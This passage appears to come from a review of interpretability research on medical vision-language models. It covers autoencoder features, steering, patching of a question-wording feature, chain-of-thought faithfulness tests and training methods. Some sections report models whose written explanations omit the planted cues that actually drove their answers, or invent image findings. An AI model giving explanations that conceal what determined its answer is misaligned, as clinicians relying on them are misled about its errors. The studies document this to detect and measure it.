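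The autoencoder's features are also not much purer than MedCLIP's original numbers. Renzulli and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the correlations of each feature or number spread over 14 diagnostic labels. The average was 2.25 bits for the features and 2.38 for the original numbers. An entropy of $H$ bits corresponds to an even spread over $2^H$ labels, so these averages are equivalent to about 4.8 and 5.2 labels.

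MedGemma both named the features and checked the names, so it could make the same mistake twice. The names aren't arbitrary, because matching them with the wrong features lowered the scores. But MedCLIP doesn't write answers, so the study can't show whether an answer would depend on these features.

An autoencoder can also rebuild activations accurately without finding anything meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) showed this with CT and MRI images by training autoencoders on two trained image encoders and on an untrained network with random weights. For the random network, the autoencoders captured up to 91.5% of the variation in the activations, but their features were of little use for recognising anatomy (AUC 0.61 to 0.65). The trained encoders' original activations reached an AUC of about 0.91,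 and the best autoencoders kept over 90% of that performance. MedSAE's autoencoder captured 98% of the variation, but the checked descriptions are better evidence of medical content, since an autoencoder can score highly even on a random network.

### Medical features in a model that writes reports

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that writes radiology reports. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on its middle layer. GPT-4o named the features and then predicted from each name where the feature would be active. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of active cases that were predicted and the share of predicted cases that were active.

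Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which is about the level of guessing. The interpretable features include pleural effusion, collapsed lung tissue and a winding or calcified aorta. Others concern writing style, such as a feature for the use of "however", which scored 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the effusion feature.

Even the feature for effusions may respond to the words "pleural effusion" instead of fluid in the image. GPT-4o named the features from text alone. The autoencoder's data were also nearly all text, because Bouzid and colleagues kept one token for each X-ray but included the radiologist's written findings. Each case had about 219 tokens on average, and at most three came from images. The features show that MAIRA-2 represents medical concepts in language, but they are much weaker evidence that it recognises those concepts in an X-ray.

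### What happens when researchers turn a feature up

To test whether MAIRA-2's features affect its reports, Bouzid and colleagues used steering. They added a feature's direction to the activations $h$ at every token,

$$h' = h + \alpha w_i,$$

with $\alpha = 10$, and compared the new report with the original for 7,906 cases. A language model judged whether the intended concept had changed and whether anything else had.

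Sometimes this worked as intended. In one case, the original report stated that there was no effusion. After the researchers turned up the effusion feature, the new report for the same X-ray described a small effusion on the left, but it also mentioned possible collapsed lung tissue. For this feature, 27.4% of reports changed both in the intended way and in other ways.

Steering a feature rarely changed only the intended concept. Even the most successful feature did so in only 11.3% of reports. Several features changed over half of the reports but hardly affected the intended concept. In one report, turning up a feature named for notifying a doctor by telephone added a pneumothorax. Steering changed nothing in about 35% of cases.

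MAIRA-2 may have medical concepts despite these failures. A feature may be mislabeled or combine several concepts, and some reports already mention the finding that the researchers were trying to add. When steering succeeds, it shows that a feature can change a report, but not that the model normally uses it, because steering adds a signal that wasn't there. To test whether the model normally uses the feature, researchers have to remove or reverse the feature's naturally occurring activity.

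### Choosing features by the mistakes they cause

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) removed natural activity in three models that write chest X-ray reports (RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne). They chose features by their effects instead of their names. At each of four layers, they took about 500 features whose activity differed between good and bad reports. They set each one to zero in turn, generated reports for 100 X-rays and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic grader that compares a report with the radiologist's. They then steered the models by setting harmful features to zero and doubling helpful ones.

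On 3,314 test cases, steering raised RadVLM's average GREEN score from 27.7 to 28.8, but it also increased the number of errors.

| Type of error | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score can rise because of how GREEN calculates it. A report with $M$ matched findings and $E$ errors scores $M/(M+E)$. Turning a missing finding into a match raises $M$ by one and lowers $E$ by one, so the numerator grows while the denominator stays the same. A false finding only increases the denominator, which usually lowers the score by less than a new match raises it. Steering mostly made the model more likely to report findings. The balance between missing and false findings was better on a second collection, IU-Xray, with 850 fewer missing findings and 223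 more false ones.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked up where 12 of the features were most active and found mainly habits of report writing. Some features responded to phrases such as "There is no evidence of", and others to stock descriptions of clear lungs or to lists of absent diseases at the end of a report. One responded when RadVLM kept repeating the same sentence about an artificial heart valve. Features like these affected how many diseases the model missed or invented.

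The individual effects are uncertain, though. One feature reduced location errors by 0.09 per report, or only nine across the 100 X-rays. With about 500 candidates per layer and four types of error, some features would seem to have an effect of that size by chance. The researchers also based their description of what each feature responds to on their own reading of a few snippets.

The "universal boosts" in the title are helpful features that seem to work alike in all three models. The comparison uses only the average effects of each model's features on four types of error. For helpful features, these averages were very similar across models (cosine similarity 0.91 to 0.95), but two models can have similar averages without sharing a feature that has the same meaning.

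### A feature for formal wording

The clearest evidence that an internal feature affects yes-or-no answers comes from the PSF-Med study of rewording. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which MedGemma-4B gave opposite answers to two wordings of a question about the same X-ray. They passed the activations at layer 17 through a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that changed between the two wordings. Feature 3818 was among those that changed most.

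Feature 3818 seems to track how formal the question is. Its activity was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it isn't just responding to the word "evidence". Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" MedGemma tended to answer No to formal questions and Yes to casual ones. Even the published examples include exceptions, such as a No to "Does this show atelectasis?" and a Yes to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

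To test whether the feature caused the flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan used activation patching. Let $x_{\text{para}}$ be the activations for the reworded question and $\Delta f_{3818}$ the feature's activity for that question minus its activity for the original. They ran the reworded question again with the activations

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{para}} - \Delta f_{3818}\, w_{3818}.$$

This resets one feature to the value it had with the original wording and leaves the X-ray, the question and the layer's other activations unchanged.

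On average, the patch undid 44.8% of the change in the margin between Yes and No, but it restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases (15%). The second percentage is much lower because the answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. For example, if rewording moves the margin from 1 to −2, undoing 45% of that change brings it back to −0.65, and the answer is still No.

The patch undid a similar share of the change for every finding, from 40% for atelectasis to 48% for an enlarged heart. We would expect this if the feature tracks wording rather than a particular disease.

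Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried setting the feature to zero for every question, which they call clamping:

$$x_{\text{clamped}} = x - f_{3818}\, w_{3818}.$$

They tested this on 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions. As a control, they clamped another feature that had similar average activity but didn't predict flips. They also tried rewriting every question in a standard form without changing the activations.

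| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer on a blank image | Answer changed with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature 3818 clamped | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Control feature clamped | 15.4% | 78.1% | 66.3% | 30.9% |
| Question rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |

Clamping Feature 3818 prevented flips on about 210 questions but produced about 57 more wrong answers, so the feature must have helped with some questions. After clamping, the answers depended slightly more on the image but were less accurate overall. On PadChest, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

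It is odd that a flip rate of 12.4% remained after the software rewrote the questions. If every wording becomes "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", the model receives the same input each time and should give the same answer. Some flips are still possible because the software left 12% of questions unchanged when it didn't recognise the finding. The remaining flip rate suggests that the software often failed to give all versions of a question the same form.

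### What Feature 3818 proves

The patching experiment is direct evidence that a surface feature can change a clinical answer. The researchers changed one feature that tracks the style of the question and left the X-ray alone. The answer moved back towards what it had been, although a diagnosis shouldn't depend on how formally the doctor asks. A fall in accuracy after rewording is weaker evidence because it could have many causes.

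But this doesn't show that surface features matter more to MedGemma than medical ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two questions about the same X-ray, so the features they found were bound to respond to wording. To find features that respond to disease, researchers could ask the same question about two X-rays with opposite labels, then patch the features that differ. They would also have to check that those features don't just respond to drains or other differences between the patients.

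The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and Feature 3818 explains only part of the flips there. In 43 of the 158 cases, the patch undid less than a quarter of the change in the margin. Clamping any of four other features that changed strongly with rewording also reduced flips by at least 18%. Some of the 158 flips, such as the one between atelectasis and lung collapse, may not be errors.

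The study also applied the same patch in 158 cases where the answer had *not* flipped, and the margin hardly moved. This check is less convincing than it seems, because the patch only undoes the difference in Feature 3818 between the two wordings. If the feature barely differed in those cases, the patch had almost nothing to undo. The control feature in the table is a better comparison.

The feature may also represent something different in MedGemma, because the autoencoder was trained on activations from Google's general-purpose Gemma, and medical training may have changed what some directions mean. The causal result doesn't depend on what the feature represents, since removing the direction changes the answers either way. The label "formal wording" is less certain because it is based on how the feature responds to a small set of prompts.

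### What a plot of embeddings can show

Jiang and colleagues blame inconsistent answers on poor alignment of medical concepts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and an embedding plot reduces it to a point in two dimensions. Such plots, including those for their RoMed dataset, don't directly show poor alignment, because questions with the same meaning may be far apart in a plot even if the model connects their concepts.

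The distance between two points doesn't determine whether the answers differ. Suppose the margin between Yes and No is a simple weighted sum of the activations, $m = w \cdot h + b$. When rewording changes the activations by $\Delta h$, the margin changes by

$$\Delta m = w \cdot \Delta h = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta h$. A large change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the answer, while a small one along $w$ can flip it. A plot shows at best roughly how large $\Delta h$ is, and the reduction to two dimensions can distort even that.

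In PSF-Med, the similarity between two questions was a poor predictor of whether the model's answer changed between them. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured similarity with BioClinicalBERT, and it averaged 0.966 for pairs with different answers and 0.969 for pairs with the same answer. The correlation between similarity and answer changes was −0.09, so similarity accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

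The link between distance and flips looks much stronger across the five types of rewording, but that is entirely due to the type that changes how the question frames presence or absence. These rewordings, which are doubtful as paraphrases, had the largest distances and the most flips. Among the other four types, the one with the smallest average distance had the highest flip rate.

Clusters in a plot can also form for reasons unrelated to medicine. For example, questions about "pneumothorax" may lie close together because they all contain that word. It would be better evidence of a shared concept if "pneumothorax" lay closer to "collapsed lung" than to "pneumonia", which is spelled more like it. Even then, to test whether the answer uses the concept, researchers would have to swap the activations for "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung", keep the X-ray the same, and check that the answer doesn't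 change.

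## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Most users of a medical model can't inspect its activations, but they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning is plausible if a clinician would find it medically sensible. It is faithful if the answer depends on it, so that different reasoning would have produced a different answer. Reasoning can be plausible without being faithful, for example when the question's wording determines the answer and the model describes a disease to match. It can also be faithful but wrong, because the answer can depend on a false description of an X-ray.

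Two wordings of one question can produce two plausible chains of thought that contradict each other. In this invented example, a model receives the same chest X-ray twice:

- "Is there a pleural effusion?" The model writes that the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm is blunted on the left, that fluid collects there first, and that the answer is Yes.
- "Is there fluid around the lung?" The model writes that the angle is sharp on both sides, that fluid would have blunted it, and that the answer is No.

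Each answer follows from the description before it, but the same angle can't be both blunted and sharp. Someone who read only one reply would have no reason to doubt it. Both replies could still be faithful to how the model reached its answers, if the wording changed the description and the description then determined the answer.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems six difficult cases from real patients, each once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open question. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, physicians passed a system on one version and failed it on the other. Each system answered each version only once, so some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

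### Changing one detail in the model's reasoning

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) test faithfulness with CoT-Mediate, a method that edits a model's written reasoning. They applied it to LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, using 1,000 VQA-RAD questions per model. The main results cover the closed questions, just over 500 per model.

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
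2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body, the presence of a finding, its severity or the diagnosis. It also states which answer the edited reasoning implies.
3. As a control, GPT-4o-mini rewords the original reasoning without changing any facts.
4. The model receives the same image and question again, now with the edited reasoning, and gives a new answer.
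5. The researchers check whether the new answer is the implied one.

For instance, LLaVA-Med wrote in one case that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged". If an edit makes the heart normal in size, a model that uses its reasoning should switch from Yes to No. The mediation faithfulness score is

$$\mathrm{MFS} = \frac{\text{new answers that match the edited reasoning}}{\text{questions where the edit should change the answer}} \times 100\%.$$

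Bhowal and Mahanta gave the edited text back to the model in two ways. In re-prompting, they put it in the user's message under the label "Evidence:". In prefix-forcing, they replaced the model's own reasoning with it, so the model only had to add the answer.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MFS, re-prompting | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| MFS, prefix-forcing | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answers changed by rewording alone, re-prompting | 1.7% | 2.8% |
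| Answers changed by rewording alone, prefix-forcing | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Rewording alone changed few answers, so the models were responding to the altered fact. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude from the prefix-forcing results that both models use their stated reasoning on most of these questions.

Many of the edits made the test easy, though. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words, and about 60% of its edits changed whether a finding was present. If the text just before the answer states that the heart is normal in size, the model can answer No to "Is the heart enlarged?" by doing little more than repeating that text. Without edits that change whether a finding is present, the prefix-forcing scores fall to about 55% for LLaVA-Med and 52% for MedGemma, which is still far higher than with rewording alone.

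The scores under prefix-forcing varied widely with the detail that changed (number of questions in brackets).

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 86.0% (285) | 74.3% (171) |
| Severity | 66.7% (9) | 50.0% (12) |
| Diagnosis | 65.4% (26) | 56.2% (16) |
| Side of the body | 17.2% (29) | 47.4% (38) |

Bhowal and Mahanta single out the low scores for side because confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side. But moving a finding from left to right often shouldn't change a yes-or-no answer, and the study relied on GPT-4o-mini alone to determine when it should. No clinician checked those labels, so some of the apparent failures may be correct answers.

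### Using the reasoning or deferring to any text

A model might follow the edited text because it tends to follow whatever text it receives. The re-prompting instructions encouraged this by telling the model to base its answer only on the evidence provided, so Bhowal and Mahanta deleted that instruction to measure its effect. LLaVA-Med then changed 38.0% of its answers, compared with 36.3% before, a difference that could be chance. MedGemma's rate fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of its changes were due to the instruction.

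They also varied the stated source of the edited text while keeping its wording the same. LLaVA-Med changed 38.0% of its answers when the label was "Evidence", about 26% when it named a senior radiologist or a medical student, and 18.4% when it was "Your own earlier finding". MedGemma changed 42.5% to 46.9% of its answers depending on the label, with the lowest rate for the medical student. A senior doctor's authority was therefore not the main reason either model followed the text.

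These controls apply only to re-prompting, but the conclusion that the models use their reasoning relies on prefix-forcing. A matching control for prefix-forcing would replace the model's own reasoning with another model's. If the answer followed that text just as often, the model would be continuing from whatever comes before the answer. The two methods also use different instructions, so the position of the text may not explain the whole gap between them.

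A model that relies on a shortcut can also score high on CoT-Mediate, which tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning but not whether the reasoning depends on the image. Suppose the wording of a question leads a model to write that the heart is enlarged and answer Yes. If editing the statement about the heart changes the answer, the reasoning counts as faithful even though the model didn't use the X-ray.

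MedGemma followed the false reasoning 12.4 points more often when the researchers replaced the scan with a grey picture, so the scan had been preventing some of those errors. For LLaVA-Med, the difference was only 2.4 points.

A more direct test would be to edit the image feature that the reasoning cites and check whether the answer changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes such a method. According to the paper, failing the test is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, but passing means only that the edits tried so far revealed no inconsistency. The same caution applies to CoT-Mediate.

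### When reasoning step by step lowers accuracy

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA, asking them either to answer in a single word or phrase or to reason step by step first. Accuracy was lower with step-by-step reasoning in 34 of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark. If the models reasoned well from what an image shows, we might expect written reasoning to improve their answers. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks.

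| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Chain of thought improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five benchmarks outside medicine. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical images are harder to perceive. A model describes what it sees and then reasons from that description, so a misreading of the image carries through to the answer.

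To test this, the researchers blurred images from OmniMedVQA. Accuracy fell faster with chain of thought than with direct answers. It also fell further with chain of thought when they blacked out or removed the image. This is good evidence that the chain-of-thought answers depended more on the image, but it doesn't show that misreading caused the lower accuracy on clear images.

The direct answers may instead have had an unfair advantage. They stayed relatively accurate without the image, which Wu and colleagues attribute to language priors, so some of the accuracy lost with chain of thought may never have come from reading images. The direct-answer prompt also asks for short answers, and the reference answers in these benchmarks tend to be short. That could matter most for models trained on similar questions, and might explain part of Hulu-Med's 24-point drop on SLAKE.

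### Giving the model better descriptions

If poor perception is the problem, supplying what the model failed to see should fix it. Wu and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks with boxes around the relevant regions. They added the box's location and a stronger model's description of the image to the prompt.

| Model | Direct, no help | Direct, box and description | Chain of thought, no help | Chain of thought, box and description |
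|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 84.35% | 66.16% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 85.11% | 68.71% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 85.57% | 75.77% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 88.50% | 63.24% | 77.85% |

The help improved chain-of-thought answers more than direct answers. Three of the models then scored higher with chain of thought, but by at most 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. Hulu-Med still scored over 10 points higher with direct answers.

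The description may have contained many of the answers. Three models that had scored between 66% and 82% all rose to between 84% and 86%, as we would expect if they were copying from the same text. Wrong boxes and descriptions lowered accuracy, which also fits copying. The box alone is better evidence because it contains no description. It raised Lingshu's accuracy by 7.0 points with chain of thought and 2.1 without, though a box can still reveal the answer to a question about location. In practice, someone would also have to know where to look before drawing a box for the model.

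In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more mixed result on MedThinkVQA, whose test cases have about eight images each. Models with a built-in reasoning mode usually gained 5–7 points from using it, with GPT-5.2 rising from 49.9% to 54.9%. Longer reasoning gave weaker models little or no reliable benefit and could make the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, substantially worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to models repeating an early misreading and building on it.

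The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues prompted models to reason about mostly short questions, while Yao and colleagues used reasoning modes on long diagnostic cases, where there is more to work out. However, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) found that more reasoning effort brought negligible gains even on difficult radiology cases, where the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%.

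Yao and colleagues also had four models describe their findings from the images, then answer with those descriptions in the prompt. Accuracy fell for all four, by 7.0 to 9.5 points in GPT-5's case. When Bhowal and Mahanta gave MedGemma its own unedited reasoning as evidence, its accuracy also fell, from 80.8% to 71.8%. But when Yao and colleagues replaced the model's description with an expert's summary of the images, GPT-5 gained 42 points. This suggests that the models can reason from good descriptions but often fail to produce them. The size of the gain probably overstates this failure, because the summaries come from published teaching cases written by people who knew the diagnosis.

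### What clinicians find in the reasoning

Grading only the final answer misses errors in the reasoning. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians assess GPT-4V's explanations on image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, but 35.5% of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation. The most common flaw was misreading the image, which occurred in 27.2% of correct answers. Gu and colleagues also found invented visual features in explanations of correct answers. Models write similar explanations for images they never received.

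Newer systems still make such mistakes. One ClinEdge case was designed so that the patient's history conflicts with the X-ray. All seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, chose the correct option, but the physicians failed three of them for misreading the image. We can't tell from one case how common this is.

A correct answer after a false description suggests that the model got the answer some other way, perhaps from the patient's history or the answer options. It doesn't prove this, because the mistake may be in a detail that didn't affect the diagnosis.

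Clinicians' reviews differ on whether misreading images is the models' main weakness. In Yao and colleagues' study, two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44, of which 34 involved misread images and 10 involved faulty reasoning. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) reports the reverse for neurology. Two neurologists attributed 51% of 100 wrong answers to faulty reasoning, 27% to misread images, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing knowledge.

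The mix of cases may explain the difference. Both counts also rely on the written reasoning to show where the model went wrong. If the reasoning is unfaithful, a model can describe the right findings but get its wrong answer from something else, and a grader would record the error as faulty reasoning.

### Planting a misleading cue

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by planting a cue that favours a wrong answer. They then check whether the model follows the cue and whether its explanation mentions it.

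Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did this with 50 simple pictures of coloured polygons on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had named the right colour. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model chose it 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation mentioned no cue. When a text hint for the same wrong colour was added, the model made 49 errors, but its explanation mentioned no cue in only six of them.

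Of the 49 fuller explanations, 35 mentioned the text hint but not the marks. Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't make it more accurate. On 40 of the pictures, unexplained errors fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the wrong colour 39 times.

The closest medical test is by Moll and colleagues (2025), who added fake radiologist opinions, leaked answers and misleading boxes to chest X-ray questions. According to Bhowal and Mahanta's summary, text cues affected explanations more than image cues did, and good explanations didn't reliably accompany correct answers.

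Other medical studies measure only whether the answer changes. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models chest X-rays with clinical text and asked whether each X-ray was normal. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but only to 82% when the X-ray came from such a patient instead. A faithful explanation of most of these answers would have to cite the text. Restrepo and colleagues didn't examine explanations, so we don't know how often GPT-5's would have cited the text.

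False reasoning given to a model may also mislead it, but the evidence is weak. In *Med-StepBench*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot false statements about cancer scans. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the false statements when they were shown alone and 70% when they came with a supporting rationale written by a clinician. But only about half of the statements it flagged were false. If half of all the statements were false, as in two of the benchmark's four parts, flagging statements at random would have been correct about as often.

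### Can the reasoning still help people catch errors?

Written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that the right lung is fully expanded but the X-ray shows it collapsed, a radiologist can spot the error whether or not the answer depended on that sentence. The physicians who graded GPT-4V's explanations found problems that they couldn't have seen from its accuracy alone. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* also used models' reasoning to classify their errors, including cases where a model's summary didn't match its own findings.

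The best evidence that written reasoning helps doctors comes from a randomised trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

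Spitzer and colleagues' data don't clearly support their conclusion that explanations help doctors notice and correct the model's errors. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25.0–30.6% of the time with the plain output. The step-by-step advice was also right slightly more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but there was no significant benefit in the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

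A convincing explanation can also make a wrong answer harder to reject. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with a model's help. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised the odds that they would accept incorrect ones by 71%. In one case, a model mistook a benign tumour for a cancer and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, so less expert readers, who most need an explanation, may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

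## Can training make models rely on medical evidence?

Researchers have trained models to answer reworded questions consistently, to reason their way to correct answers, and to change their answers when the image changes. A model usually improves on the kind of test it was trained for. Checking whether it now relies on medical evidence requires a test that the training didn't cover. For instance, a model trained on reworded questions should also be tested on whether its answers change when the X-ray is swapped for a different one.

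### Training on reworded questions

Jiang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med with a method they call consistency and contrastive learning (CCL). Each training question $q_0$ comes with three rewordings, $q_1$ to $q_3$, one for each level of change in RoMed. The first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = -\sum_{k=0}^{3} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q_k, I).$$

The part they describe as "knowledge-anchored" is the ordinary training loss applied to four wordings with the same answer $y$. It contains no source of medical knowledge, such as SLAKE's graph of facts, and it doesn't compare the model's answers to the four wordings.

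The second part does compare wordings. It averages the model's activations over the image and question into one vector, $h$ for the original question and $h_k$ for a rewording. Other questions in the same training batch have vectors $h_j^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h_k)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h_k)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h_j^-)/\tau}},$$

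where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as a question's vector moves closer to those of its rewordings and away from those of other questions. Training minimises the average of the two parts.

A model can lower the contrastive loss by encoding which image it received, even if it doesn't recognise that two questions mean the same thing. This works because a question and its rewordings share an image, while other questions in the batch usually have different ones.

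CCL greatly improved scores on RoMed. With the StableLM version of LLaVA-Med, recall on the open VQA-RAD questions rose from 26.5% to 48.1%, and accuracy on the closed ones from 61.9% to 79.8%. Scores on the original questions improved too. The paper's abstract reports a 50% gain in consistency, but the mean absolute deviations fell by only 18–28%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the Phi-2 version with each part of the loss alone.

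| Training | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, closed | PathVQA, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 35.6% | 63.9% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Consistency only | 40.7% | 65.0% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive only | 44.5% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 54.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

On closed questions, the "knowledge-anchored" part adds less than two points by itself. This fits the paper's finding that ordinary fine-tuning on the RoMed training set hardly helped, so the extra data alone can't explain the improvement. The two parts work much better together. On PathVQA, they add 0.8 and 5.9 points separately but 18.7 together, and the paper doesn't establish why.

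The same three models wrote the training and test rewordings, using the same three levels of change, so RoMed tests LLaVA-Med on the kinds of rewording used in CCL training. Jiang and colleagues report no test with a missing or swapped image. CCL may have taught LLaVA-Med more medicine, or it may have replaced a shortcut that worked for one wording with one that works for several.

### Training two answers to agree

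Sadanandan and Behzadan train directly on the disagreement between two wordings. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of Yes and No that MedGemma-4B gives for a question and its paraphrase, and $y$ the correct answer. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)\right] - \log p(y) - \log p'(y).$$

The bracket measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is zero whenever they match, even if both answers are wrong, so training on it alone led the model to answer Yes to every question. The last two terms prevent this by rewarding the correct answer.

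The researchers used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. They applied it to layers 15–19, around the layer where they had found Feature 3818, and trained on 500 pairs of questions. On 158 test questions, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. Applying LoRA to layers 0–10 instead stabilised the margin between Yes and No even more, so the layer where a feature is easiest to find isn't necessarily the best place to intervene.

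In the revised PSF-Med paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare this approach with adapting all 34 layers.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR accuracy | MIMIC-CXR flips | PadChest accuracy | PadChest flips | VinDr-CXR accuracy | VinDr-CXR flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3% | 6.7% | 59.0% | 13.1% | 57.2% | 12.7% |
| Layers 15–19 adapted | 89.9% | 4.2% | 82.1% | 7.5% | 74.7% | 8.5% |
| All layers adapted | 84.3% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 10.3% | 53.5% | 5.8% |

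The fully adapted model has the fewest flips on two of the three collections, but the lowest accuracy of the three models on all three collections. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it memorised text patterns. That is plausible, but a stronger tendency to give the less common answer would also lower its accuracy on PadChest.

Favouring the more common answer could likewise explain much of the other model's rise to 82.1%. Adapting layers 15–19 raised accuracy only from 66.4% to 69.4% on a set of 250 PadChest questions with equal numbers of Yes and No answers. The full question set seems far from balanced. GPT-5-mini scored 5.6% on a sample of hard PadChest questions, and a model can hardly score that low on yes-or-no questions unless it favours one answer and the other is nearly always correct.

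The improvement in consistency carries over to PadChest and VinDr-CXR, which come from other hospitals. But those tests still rely on rewording, which the models were trained on. The researchers ran blank-image and swap tests after clamping Feature 3818, but did not run them on either adapted model.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Many recent medical models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, trained Qwen2.5-VL this way:

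1. The model writes eight responses to the same question.
2. Each response gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it has the right format and the right answer, and −1 otherwise.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

4. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Huang and colleagues therefore removed questions that a small model almost never answered correctly and questions that it answered correctly quite often.

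The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so a correct answer gets 1 whether the model read the slide correctly or guessed from the answer options.

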